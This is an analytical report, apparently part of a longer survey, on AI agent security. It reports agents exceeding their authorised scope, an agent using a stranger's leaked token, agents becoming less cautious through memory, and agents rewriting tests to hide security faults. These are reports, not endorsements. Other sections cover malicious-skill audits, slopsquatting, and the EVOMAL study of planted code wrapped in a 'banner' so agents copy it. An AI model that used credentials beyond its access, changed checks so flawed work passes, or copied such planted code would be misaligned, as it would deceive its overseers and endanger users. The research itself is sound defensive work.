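A coding agent fixing the leap-year bug works under very different conditions. Nobody has told it to break into anything, and it normally runs with the vendor's safeguards on. Anthropic says its deployed safeguards would have blocked what its models did, and OpenAI says its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Both claims are plausible, but the companies are assessing their own safeguards, which were absent during these events.

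Anthropic's six runs amount to about one in 23,500, and AISI's ten to one in 12. Neither rate is a useful estimate for an agent that maintains a library, because the two groups of runs differed in their models, their tasks and how easily an agent could reach real systems. The tests may also have encouraged attacks by looking like exercises. AISI could not tell when its agents were treating their targets as real, and it considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its Astra results.

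OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, by contrast, presents the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the launch announcement for leaving out the outside results. OpenAI's findings and the outside results could both be right, since a model may stay within its scope more often on everyday tasks and still exceed it in a hacking test when the permitted routes have failed.

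The best evidence that the problem extends beyond hacking tests comes from a training run at OpenAI in May. An agent needed a protein data file that it could not find. It had permission to use the internet, and it searched Hugging Face with a user's token that somebody had accidentally exposed online. The task had nothing to do with security, and the agent caused no reported damage. But it used a stranger's identity because its own access was not enough, which is close to NIST's warning about agents finding forgotten credentials. This happened in training, not deployment, and OpenAI had not meant to set tasks that agents could not complete. However, coding agents in ordinary use also run into missing files and failed logins, often on laptops that hold other credentials.

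Models are also getting better at obtaining credentials. In a test reported in December, AISI asked models to recover an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, from a well-defended simulated network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the newer model's median cost was $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models were told to take the hash, so the test doesn't show a tendency to exceed instructions. AISI had again disabled the safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended.

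### No self-modification needed

A fixed model with a difficult task and a working credential was enough to produce each of these cases. None required the agent to make lasting changes to its own weights, memory, instructions or tools, so they are separate from identity drift, in which the agent itself changes.

The Hugging Face incident comes closest to self-modification. The research model's agents devised the second message board after training that took place while the first was in use, so the earlier agents' behaviour may have influenced the later ones. But OpenAI ran that training, and its report does not establish that the model learned the technique there. The board stored information that agents used in later runs, much as a memory folder would, but it was on a shared server and not part of any one agent. The same is true of the accounts that Mythos 5 left on GitHub. Reviewing every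 change to an agent's skills and notes would therefore have missed both the board and the accounts.

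## Counts and surveys of credentials, agents and malicious skills

Incident reports rarely show how common an attack is, so some researchers have collected every skill in a marketplace, or every public code change in a year, and counted the bad ones. Outsiders cannot scan the accounts inside companies, so figures for those come mostly from surveys.

### The audit of 98,380 skills

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for deliberately malicious skills in two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Both list skills from public GitHub repositories without vetting them. The researchers collected 98,380 skills in January.

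The researchers first searched the scripts in each skill for suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords or downloads and runs another program. A language model checked the written instructions for attempts to manipulate the agent. This left 4,287 candidates. The researchers ran each one in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting a server that their documentation did not mention. Two researchers then reviewed all 762 independently and counted a skill as malicious only if both agreed. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the collection. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools, including password managers and security testing programs.

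One of the 157 malicious skills was an almost word-for-word copy of a skill for making slide presentations, with three added lines instructing the agent to run a "backup" script that quietly uploaded the user's files to an outside server. The registries removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them.

The true number was higher, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds and some malware waits longer than that. Liu and colleagues rechecked a tenth of the candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks their test had missed. Applied to all the unconfirmed candidates, that rate adds about 78 skills and raises the malicious share to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code that would run only under conditions the test had not met. If all of that code were malicious, the share would be about 4%. The real figure is probably much closer to 0.24%, since many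 ordinary programs contain code that seldom runs, but Liu and colleagues did not establish how much of the dormant code was harmful. They also did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

A single publisher made 85 of the 157 malicious skills from one template, imitating a different brand each time. Without that publisher, the malicious share would have been 0.07%. Later work, including the EVOMAL experiments on planted code, cites the audit, but the market has grown since January. When Liu and colleagues looked again later in 2026, they found about 1.2 million skills, 12.6 times as many as before.

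### Why other audits found far more

The problem was much worse on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. In *ClawHavoc* (2026), the security company Koi initially counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%. By 16 February the count had risen to 824, but the marketplace had grown to over 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen below 8%. Another company, Bitdefender, found malicious code in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks, according to Unit 42.

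A few large campaigns account for most of the malicious skills counted. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, includes 703 from ClawHub. Of these, 607 offer to do something harmless but first require the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. When one group can upload hundreds of near-identical skills, the share of skills that are malicious depends more on how persistently that group uploads them than on the number of attackers.

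Other high figures count skills that look risky, whatever their authors intended. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that flagged 26.1% of skills and a Cisco scanner that rated 10.7% critical. A skill that reads a cloud password and sends it over the internet may be stealing it or logging in to the user's own cloud account as requested. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) highlights this difference and cites Koc and colleagues, who point out that a benign skill can still be risky if it gives an agent too much authority.

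Scanners that are good at finding malware can still produce mostly false alarms when malware is rare. In *MalSkillBench*, one scanner caught 98% of the malicious skills but also flagged about 23% of the harmless ones, as calculated from the benchmark's error counts. At the same rates, it would flag nearly all of the 157 confirmed malicious skills in the January collection, along with about 23,000 others. The harmless skills in a benchmark may be harder to judge than average, so the real number of false alarms could be lower. Even so, a scanner would need a far lower error rate for its raw count to be a reasonable estimate of the number of malicious skills.

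### Skills that turned malicious after gaining users

An audit checks a skill only as it is on the day of the audit. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a family of skills that an attacker published in July 2026 on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. These skills would have passed an audit for most of their first week.

On 2 July the attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and its skills into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. By 5 July the copied skills, still identical to the originals, were listed on skills.sh and had begun to collect installs. On 11 July the attacker added a set-up guide to them, which an agent would open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. The guide contained a command to download and run a program that searched over 100 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials,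 npm and PyPI tokens and other secrets. The main skill files did not contain this command, so a user who read only those could easily have missed it.

The skills stayed on the registry for 22 days after that. Vercel and GitHub removed them on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI in July, and defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other in under one hour. The comparison covers only one attacker, but it is unusually direct because the skills and the packages sent stolen credentials to the same server.

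By early August, skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs for the family. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described the figure as downloads in its headline, but the article explains that it does not count unique users. Zenity Labs does not know how many people were affected.

The total of 1.7 million probably greatly overstates the number of installations. On 11 July the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and all six skills together showed 46,600, an average of almost 7,800 each. Weeks later, several skills had counters near 300,000. The most likely explanation is that people usually installed the whole set, which raised all six counters at once. If so, the total represents about 280,000 installations of the set, some of them repeats by the same person or by automated jobs. The attacker may also have inflated the counters to get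 the skills onto the registry's trending list. An installation did harm only if something then triggered the malware, such as an agent opening the set-up guide.

### How a small share can reach many people

Measuring malicious skills as a share of registry entries gives a skill that nobody uses the same weight as one that thousands of people install. Suppose a registry holds 100,000 skills with a total of 10 million installs. Six malicious skills would be 0.006% of the entries, but if they had 1.7 million installs, they would account for 17% of all installs. The exact number of people behind the Paperclip counters is uncertain, but the trending list probably exposed those six skills to far more users than most of the 157 in the January audit reached.

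A developer who installs 20 skills at random from a registry where 0.16% are malicious has about a 3% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. If 100 developers at a company each do this independently, the chance that at least one of them installs a malicious skill is about 96%. In practice, developers don't choose at random but tend to prefer popular skills, which protects them until an attacker's skill becomes popular.

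A skill that steals a publishing token can also harm people who never installed it, as the npm worms did.

### Credentials in public code

Developers regularly publish credentials by accident, so attackers do not always need malware to find them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets (passwords, keys and certificates left in code) in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such secrets, but its sample was large, at about 1.94 billion commits.

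Most of the increase came from people writing more code. Public commits grew by 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The number per active developer barely changed. GitGuardian also added 105 detectors during the year, which would raise the count even if developers leaked no more than before. This matters most for AI services. Their leaked credentials rose 81% to 1.28 million, but the company also reported 80% more AI-specific detectors than in 2024.

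Leaked credentials are dangerous while they work, and many work for years. Of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022, over 64% were still valid when it retested them in January 2026. GitGuardian's summary gives this as 64% of all secrets leaked in 2022, which overstates the result because the figure covers only secrets confirmed as valid.

GitGuardian also found that 3.2% of 2025 commits naming Claude Code as a co-author contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all commits. By December, the rate had dropped to 13 secrets per 1,000 commits, about the same as for people working without AI. The annual figure is higher than the worst month's rate of 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%, which is impossible for an average, so GitGuardian may have calculated the two differently. For much of the year, Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long as human ones, which could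 explain most of the gap between their rates. The December rate is the better guide to current practice, though it is nearly a year old and covers only commits that carry the co-author label.

The data stolen by the Shai-Hulud 2.0 worm is a better source than public commits for studying the credentials that stay on developers' machines. GitGuardian analysed this data for 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, with over 100 on each of 5% of the machines. At least 3,760 of the secrets still worked, or roughly one for every two machines. A typical working credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting it from one file would not have removed it.

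These figures help constrain p, the chance in the earlier worm estimate that an installation exposes a usable publishing credential. They cover credentials of every kind, most of which cannot publish a package, so p should be well below one half. But 59% of the machines were build runners, which often hold publishing credentials.

### Invented packages and automatic installs

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register such a name, publish malware under it and wait for somebody to install it, a technique called slopsquatting. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist.

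Churilov reused the questions from an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, in which commercial models from 2024 invented 5.2% of packages on average and open-source models invented 21.7%. The leading commercial models have therefore improved only a little. DeepSeek's openly available model, at 4.8%, now does about as well, although smaller open models may still do much worse.

The 2026 rates come from the fourth version of the paper, published in November, which lowered Churilov's earlier estimates by about a fifth. Earlier versions relied on old package lists and often misclassified correct code as referring to invented packages. They counted some Python import names as missing packages because the name used to import a package can differ from the name used to install it.

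An invented package name is harmless until somebody registers it. Of 2,282 such names, 25 became real packages within about six months, and at least one contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others. Some may belong to researchers or defenders, who also reserve names to keep attackers from using them. Researchers or defenders may also hold some of the hundreds of empty package names that Zenity Labs found. According to TechRadar, Zenity Labs believes attackers are saving those names for later.

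Churilov's method counts a name as invented only if no package had it when the model produced it, so it misses invented names that squatters had already registered. Such misses may be common for weaker models. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a developer's own computer and found that half of the names they made up already existed on PyPI as poor-quality squats or lookalikes. Many of its 300 prompts were designed to bait the model into a mistake, so that proportion may not hold for everyday questions.

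The danger also depends on how often agents install packages. The security company Bloom Security estimates that they install about 70 a month on a typical endpoint, meaning a laptop or other work device, and close to 350 on a developer's machine, or about 16 every working day, not counting dependencies. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports the estimate, which is based on monitoring data from "dozens of organizations", but the number of machines is not given. It is also unclear whether Bloom counted a package again each time an agent reinstalled it, as agents often do when they set up a fresh copy of a project.

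The two sets of figures together give a rough estimate of the risk from invented names. If an agent tried to install 350 packages a month and 4% of the names were invented, it would request 14 invented names a month. If somebody had registered 1% of those names, the agent would install a stranger's package about once every seven months, though usually a harmless one. This rate is probably too high for a capable agent, which can search the registry before it installs anything, because Churilov tested models answering questions without access to tools.

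### What the surveys can support

In November 2026 SailPoint, which sells identity security, published survey results on agents in large organisations. According to Help Net Security's *In 2027, “the agent did it” stops being an excuse*, 79% of enterprises have agents in production but only 2% have identity controls designed for them. Machine identities outnumber human identities 45 to one, and agents make up 22% of non-human accounts.

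Multiplying the last two figures gives

45 × 0.22 = 9.9

or about ten agent accounts for every person. A company with 5,000 employees would have nearly 50,000. If the 21% of enterprises without agents are part of the average, the rest would need about 12.5 per person. A few technology companies may have that many, but it is hard to believe of a typical bank or retailer. Perhaps the two figures have different bases. The 45 might include certificates and devices, for example, while the 22% might refer only to accounts that can log in.

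Readers often judge a survey by its sample size, which Help Net Security does not give for SailPoint. Another survey on non-human identities, which the Cloud Security Alliance published with Oasis Security in January 2026, reportedly had 383 respondents. For a random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error on a share p is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 383 responses, the margin of error is five percentage points for a share of 50%, and smaller for shares nearer 0% or 100%. A result of 2% would represent about eight people, and the true value could plausibly lie between 1% and 4%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

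But the formula assumes that everyone in the target group was equally likely to answer. People are more likely to complete a survey on AI agents if their company uses agents. Suppose 65% of companies have agents in production and these companies are twice as likely to respond as the others. The survey result would then be 79%, an error of 14 points, and a larger sample would not reduce it.

Sponsors can also influence the results, even when every respondent answers honestly, by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline. SailPoint and Oasis both sell products for managing non-human identities, so they benefit if companies appear to lack such products.

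The counts may depend most on how "identity" is defined. The maintainer of the date library has one release workflow, which an administrator might count as one machine identity. But GitHub creates a new token for every job, so at ten jobs a day another administrator could count 3,650 identities in a year. The maintainer also uses a coding agent every day, but it runs under her own user account and might not appear in either count.

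SailPoint's 2% figure depends just as much on wording. In the same research, 24% of enterprises "govern agentic security", but only 2% have identity controls designed for agents. A company that gives each agent an ordinary service account with narrow permissions could reasonably report the first but not the second. SailPoint divides 79 by 2 to get what it calls a 40:1 agent security gap. Dividing by 24 instead gives a gap of about 3:1.

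## Experiments on agents that learn without an attacker present

An agent can become less cautious without anyone attacking it. To measure this, researchers compare an agent's behaviour before and after it learns from ordinary work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe *Your Agent May Misevolve* as the first systematic study of this kind. They call the problem "misevolution", which means self-improvement that goes off course and leads to undesirable or harmful results.

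The experiments tested four pathways: the agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow. Lin and colleagues later used the same four parts in their formula. Three of the experiments below use RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests to write malware. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, graded the answers. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the agent clearly declined, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that succeeded. The harmful requests appear only in the test, after the agent has finished learning.

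### Changes to the model and the workflow

For the model pathway, Shao and colleagues examined Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results. A Python interpreter checks the answers, so the method needs no outside data. A small coding model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family refused 50 of the malware requests (31.3%) before this training and one (0.6%) afterwards. In a separate run, the researchers tested two models every ten training steps for 200 steps and saw safety decline gradually.

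The experiment on the workflow pathway used AFlow, which tries different arrangements of steps around a fixed model and keeps those that score best. AFlow ran for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The highest-scoring workflow wrote three answers to each problem and picked one. On the malware requests, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

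Nothing in the winning workflow looks dangerous, but the step that picks an answer tended to prefer the more detailed one, and a refusal contains little detail. Suppose each of the three drafts refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the picker chooses a refusal only if it has no alternative. The workflow would then refuse

0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

of requests, close to the 5.6% measured. Drafts from one model are unlikely to be independent, so the match may be partly luck, but it shows how a step meant to improve quality can remove most refusals.

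### Three rounds of bug fixing

The memory experiment is closest to how coding agents work today. An agent built on the large coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked for three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from open-source Python projects. It summarised its work into strategies and lessons. Shao and colleagues then put these summaries into the agent's prompt as memory and gave it the malware requests.

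| Result on 160 malware requests | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |

After learning, the agent refused 87 requests, down from 159, and successful attacks rose from one to 33. The other 40 answers were neither refusals nor successful attacks, probably because the agent wrote irrelevant or incomplete code.

The weights were identical in both tests, but the memory had changed the input. If x is the request, M(x) the stored experience that goes with it and θ the weights alone, the agent's answer is

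y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

where π_θ is the fixed model and the brackets mean that it reads both texts together. Before learning, M(x) is empty. Afterwards it is full of accounts of how to finish programming tasks, with little or nothing about when to decline one. A request for malware then reaches the model looking like the next job in a series.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment alone does not prove it. The second prompt was much longer than the first and also told the agent that it could use earlier strategies to complete the current task. All the tests after learning used one agent's memory, so another agent's memory might have had a larger or smaller effect.

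An agent can also learn from its memory to please the people who rate it. In a separate test with 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, the researchers gave models a short history of actions and ratings, and then a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose what had earned good ratings over what the user or the business needed. One medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

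In a 100-round simulation, a customer-service agent behaved stably until about round 60, then suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that it had just granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. Occasional checks could easily miss a change like this.

### What the tool figures measure

The study's two best-known figures need correcting. According to the summary of results, agents created and reused vulnerable tools in over 76% of cases and failed to reject malicious outside tools nearly 93% of the time.

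In the first test, eight models each attempted 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as writing a tool to unpack an archive. The second was similar but carried a security risk, such as an archive built to write files outside the intended folder. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, judged whether the agent handled the second task safely, using examples of vulnerable code as a guide.

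The 76% figure (19 of 25 cases) is for GPT-4o, the worst of the eight models, and the average was 65.5%. Both rates include cases in which the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly. The tool itself was vulnerable in 34.5% of cases on average, and in 48% for GPT-4o. With only 25 cases, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's overall rate is about 57% to 89%. It is also unclear how much harm came from reuse, since a model that wrote new code for the second task might have made the same mistake.

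The other test does involve a form of attack, since Shao and colleagues inserted malicious code into eight popular GitHub projects. This produced 371 samples, and they asked six models to turn each project into an MCP tool. The headline refusal rate of 7.28% comes from the best model. The six models together refused about 3% of the samples.

However, the prompt told the models to rely mainly on the project's readme file and to use the code only for reference. This is a fair imitation of a hurried developer, but it means the experiment tests whether a model notices danger when its instructions direct its attention elsewhere. Refusals rose steeply when the researchers asked for a safety check, one of several mitigations they tried.

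### From the laboratory to ordinary use

The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have replaced most of them. The researchers also wrote many of the situations themselves. Real customers reward honesty at least some of the time, but under the published instructions for one simulated customer, a sales agent gets high marks only if it lies about a product, which makes dishonesty the obvious lesson to learn.

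Language models did most of the judging. A human also reviewed the 40 cases on ratings, but the malware and tool results depend on a model's judgement. This is less worrying for large changes, such as the fall from 159 refusals to 87, because a clear refusal is easy to recognise and a judge would have to be very erratic to produce a fall that size. It is more worrying where the judge had to decide whether a piece of code was secure.

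Because of these weaknesses, the exact percentages are a poor guide to deployed agents. The weaknesses also leave open whether the effect is real, a question other groups studied in 2026.

### Repeating the tests with newer models

The memory result has held up best. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models learn only from harmless tasks in a web browser or a simulated household. The attack success rate then rose for every model on all three safety benchmarks. On BrowserART, which tests browser agents with harmful requests, it rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o.

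Zhao and colleagues also ran a control that the earlier experiment lacked, replacing the stored experience with an equal length of extra system instructions. GPT-4o's attack success was 37% with no experience, 51% with experience and 38% with the padding. The rise therefore came from the content of the memory, not the length of the prompt. But some of the rise reflects greater competence. In a minority of the failures they inspected, the memory had mainly helped the agent format its commands correctly, so it could now carry out a harmful task that it had previously tried and failed to complete.

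Two other studies had similar results. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) gave agents with and without memory the same stream of ordinary emails. Those with memory broke more safety rules, although the comparison does not isolate the cause. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), harmless personal memories made attacks succeed more often in most categories of harm. The effect was smallest for a system that stored abstract summaries instead of detailed episodes.

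Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the ratings test and both tool tests on 11 newer models. This is weaker confirmation than an independent repeat would be, because they work at the same Shanghai laboratory as several of the original researchers, and some people worked on both studies. GPT-5.2 behaved unsafely in none of the customer-service cases without memory and in all of them with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was never unsafe, with or without memory. The other ten models were already unsafe in 40% to 80% of the sales cases without memory, so learning cannot explain all of their unsafe behavior in those cases.

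In the tool tests, unsafe reuse averaged 43%, ranging from 24% to 56%, and models accepted 82% to 95% of the malicious projects. Both ranges are somewhat better than in 2025. None of these studies repeats the Absolute Zero or AFlow experiments, so those results still have not been replicated with 2026 models.

Learning can also make an agent more cautious, depending on what it reads. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 prompt injections on each. Attack success fell for all four, from 16 successful injections to ten for the weakest model. The forum happened to contain a lot of discussion about security, which the agent seems to have absorbed.

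### How a harmless habit spreads

The most recent test, and the most relevant to software releases, is *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton and Anthropic. Agents in the study received small chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user said that it did not need to keep asking. The agent wrote a note about this, and a new session loaded the note before a far more serious task. Some of these tasks involved credentials, deployment or the software supply chain.

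In another experiment, agents first repaired outdated tests for correct code. They then encountered correct tests that failed because the code had a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. The agents could not edit the code, so they should have left the test failing and reported the problem. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent acted without checking or changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault.

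| Model | Acts without checking, no memory | With its own note | Hides the fault, no memory | With its own note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6% | 81% | 11% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.4% | 49% | 12% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.5% | 38% | 3% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15% | 5% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% | 5% | 0% | 5% |

GPT-5.6 hid the fault in 36% of attempts without memory and 96% with it. The notes in the last column came from ten repair sessions, but a single session raised Sonnet 4.6's rate to 52%.

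Much of the damage happens when the agent summarises its sessions. Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 82% of attempts when given its own notes, but in under 1% when given the full transcripts of the same sessions. A note may keep only the rule and lose the circumstances that a transcript preserves. In a simple model by Liang and colleagues, c₀ is the setting in which acting without checking is appropriate. If the note records that condition and the agent obeys it, the share of harmful actions is zero. If the note omits it, the share rises to P(x ≠ c₀), the proportion of later tasks x that fall outside the original setting.

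Wording notes carefully does not fully solve the problem, because models also applied notes that seemed narrow too broadly. The researchers designed the situations to reveal harm, the tasks were short, and five of the six models come from Anthropic, which helped run the study. Anthropic's newest model in the table, Fable 5, looks much the safest, but a safety filter ended 39% of its test-repair sessions early. Excluding those sessions, it hid the fault about 9% of the time.

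### Caution as part of a publishing right

People don't normally ask a release agent to write malware, so the fall in refusals from 99.4% to 54.4% is only indirect evidence of how such an agent would behave. The fall matters if a stranger's bug report contains a harmful request, but an agent that skips checks or alters tests is a risk in every release.

Suppose the date library's release agent has spent a month updating outdated tests, and has recorded the rule that when a test and the code disagree, the test is wrong. A contributor then sends a change with a security flaw, and a correct test fails. The agent edits the test, the build passes, and the workflow publishes the new version with a valid provenance attestation. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, most of the altered tests passed only if the code gave the faulty result, so later fixing the flaw would have made them fail.

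An organisation deciding whether to give an agent publishing rights will probably test it with an empty memory. Sonnet 4.6 acted without checking in fewer than one in 100 coding tasks when its memory was empty, but in about four in five when its memory held a note from one small chore. A later test would reveal this identity drift only if it included the memory the agent had acquired since the first test.

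Choosing the most resistant model reduces the risk but does not remove it. Fable 5 goes ahead in 5% of the situations where it should stop and ask. If an agent with that rate meets 20 independent situations of this kind in a year, the chance that it goes ahead at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

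## Experiments on planted code that agents copy into their own skills

The agents in the previous experiments picked up bad habits from ordinary work. An attacker can exploit the same kind of learning by putting harmful code where an agent looks for examples. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on coding agents that write their own tools. Depending on the model, the agents copied planted code into new skills in 20% to 42% of tasks. Some agents kept doing this after the researchers removed every planted skill.

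### How an example becomes a new skill

The malicious skills described earlier cause harm when an agent uses the attacker's own file, which a registry can delete and a company can block by name.

Wu and colleagues studied agents that use stored skills as examples. Such an agent searches its library for the skills whose descriptions best match the current task, reads their code, writes a similar skill and saves it for later tasks. If an example contains harmful code, the agent may copy that code along with the useful parts. The researchers call this self-poisoning.

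Suppose the maintainer of the date library has an agent of this kind, and a stranger has contributed a skill that runs tests but also sends the machine's environment variables, which may include publishing tokens, to the stranger's server. When the maintainer asks for a tool that checks leap years, the agent reads the stranger's skill as an example and writes `check_leap_years` with the same hidden code. The agent doesn't need to run the stranger's skill to copy the code. If the maintainer later learns that the test skill is malicious and deletes it, `check_leap_years` stays among the agent's skills under a name that doesn't appear in any warning. The agent may then use it as an example for a third skill.

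To make agents more likely to copy the harmful code, the researchers wrapped it in a "banner" that made it look like required infrastructure. The banner had three parts: a comment that presented the code as mandatory, a line that attached the code to the skill's main function, and a call that ran the code as soon as a program loaded the skill. In the tests, the harmful code collected fake credentials and sent them to a server on the same machine.

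### Six models and 153 tasks

The library held 232 harmless skills and eight planted ones. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, the collection of Python bugs also used in the earlier memory experiment. Wu and colleagues used a fixed keyword list to select 153 of its 500 tasks whose descriptions mentioned programming tools. For each task, they asked the agent to write a reusable tool and showed it the source code of the five best-matching skills. The agent could not call those skills by name, so any infection had to come from copying.

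The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent saved a new skill containing the planted pattern. The third column covers only tasks where at least one planted skill was among the five examples. The control used the same skills without the banner or the harmful code.

| Model | Infected skill saved | Copied when shown a planted skill | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | 53% | 13.7% |
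| Devstral | 37.3% | 48% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 | 36.6% | 47% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 23.5% | 30% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 20.3% | 26% | 0.7% |
| MiniMax | 20.3% | 26% | 2.0% |

An infection requires two steps, so its rate is a product:

infection rate = chance of retrieving a planted skill × chance of copying it

A planted skill was among the examples in 120 of the 153 tasks, or 78.4%. DeepSeek copied the pattern in 64 of those 120, or 53.3%, which gives

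0.784 × 0.533 ≈ 0.418

A separate search program chose the examples, so the first factor was the same for every model. The differences between models come entirely from how often they copied. Model size predicted copying poorly, since Devstral, with 22 billion parameters, copied nearly as often as DeepSeek, with about 1.6 trillion.

Eight planted skills reached so many tasks because they offered common services, such as running tests or reading a source file. Even one planted skill infected 19.6% of DeepSeek's tasks. Smaller skill libraries were more exposed. When the researchers cut the harmless skills from 232 to 64 and kept all eight planted ones, DeepSeek's infection rate rose to 60.1%.

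Most of the copies worked. In DeepSeek's run, the agent saved a copy of the harmful code in 64 tasks, and the code contacted the server in 62 tasks. The code's purpose had little effect on how often models copied it. They copied stand-ins for ransomware, a keylogger and other malware at close to their usual rates, and DeepSeek copied a harmless timestamp function about as often as the credential-stealing code. This suggests that the models reproduced the structure of an example without judging what it did. However, the malware stand-ins had no destructive behaviour, so a model might still refuse to copy real malware.

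The results do not seem to depend on one agent program or programming language. DeepSeek's rate was about 39% for tools in Bash or JavaScript and 40% for tools in Python, using a simpler banner. Wu and colleagues found similar rates when they ran the attack through OpenHands and Claude Code. They supplied the five examples themselves in both programs and turned off Claude Code's permission prompts. The tests therefore show that these programs do not stop a model from copying, but not that Claude Code's users have a library like this one. The study's definition of a skill also excludes the written instructions that Claude Code normally loads as skills.

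### What the control counts

In one group of 15 tasks, the control rate for DeepSeek reached 60%. The control library contained no malicious skills, so this rate does not count them.

Wu and colleagues never directly define what the control counts, but in an appendix they call the same figures for DeepSeek and Devstral (13.7% and 11.8%) a "benign-copy rate", meaning how often the agent copied harmless helper code. The 60% therefore probably means that DeepSeek reused something harmless from an example in nine of 15 tasks, as this kind of agent is meant to do.

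That changes the meaning of the headline result that infection rates were up to 32 percentage points above the control. The difference measures how much more often the models copied the planted pattern than ordinary helper code. The full rate, not the difference, shows how many infections the attack caused, because an agent with no malicious example to copy would presumably have produced none. The contacts with the server support this reading, since harmless code would not have made them.

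Another test kept the harmful code but removed the banner. DeepSeek's infection rate fell from 41.8% to 11.1%, or 17 tasks. In the control, it copied harmless code in 21 tasks. If the two counts are comparable, DeepSeek copied plain malicious code about as readily as harmless code. This is the study's best evidence that the weakness comes from ordinary imitation and not only from the banner, although it comes from a single model.

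### How the choice of tasks affects the rates

The researchers asked for a reusable tool in every task, which gave the agent 153 occasions to write a skill. A coding agent that fixes a bug usually edits the program without saving a skill. The rates therefore apply to cases where an agent writes a skill, and the rate per bug fixed in ordinary work would be lower.

Selecting tasks that mentioned programming tools also raised the measured rate. The researchers also ran DeepSeek on the 347 excluded tasks and found a rate of 18.7%, which brings its rate for all 500 to 25.8%. Planted skills appeared among the examples less often in the excluded tasks, and DeepSeek copied them less often when they did. The rate varied even more by project. It was 84% on tasks from the testing tool pytest, 16% on tasks from the web framework Django, and zero on tasks from the symbolic mathematics library SymPy. The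 planted skills resembled the tools that pytest's developers need and were of little use to SymPy's.

An attacker can target one kind of task by rewriting the planted skills' descriptions to suit it, while leaving the code alone. In one such attack on Qwen3, 13 of 15 tasks produced an infected skill. This rate of 86.7% is the highest in the study, but with so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 96%. Across the 85 tasks of all three targeted kinds, Qwen3's rate was 63.5%, compared with 36.6% for the general attack.

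Some of that gain may come from the tasks rather than the new descriptions, because the general attack's rate covers a different set, the original 153 tasks. DeepSeek's rate was 84% on tasks from the pytest project under the general attack, but 67% on the 15 pytest-related tasks under the targeted one. The two groups of tasks are not the same, but the comparison shows that some tasks were easy targets before anyone rewrote a description.

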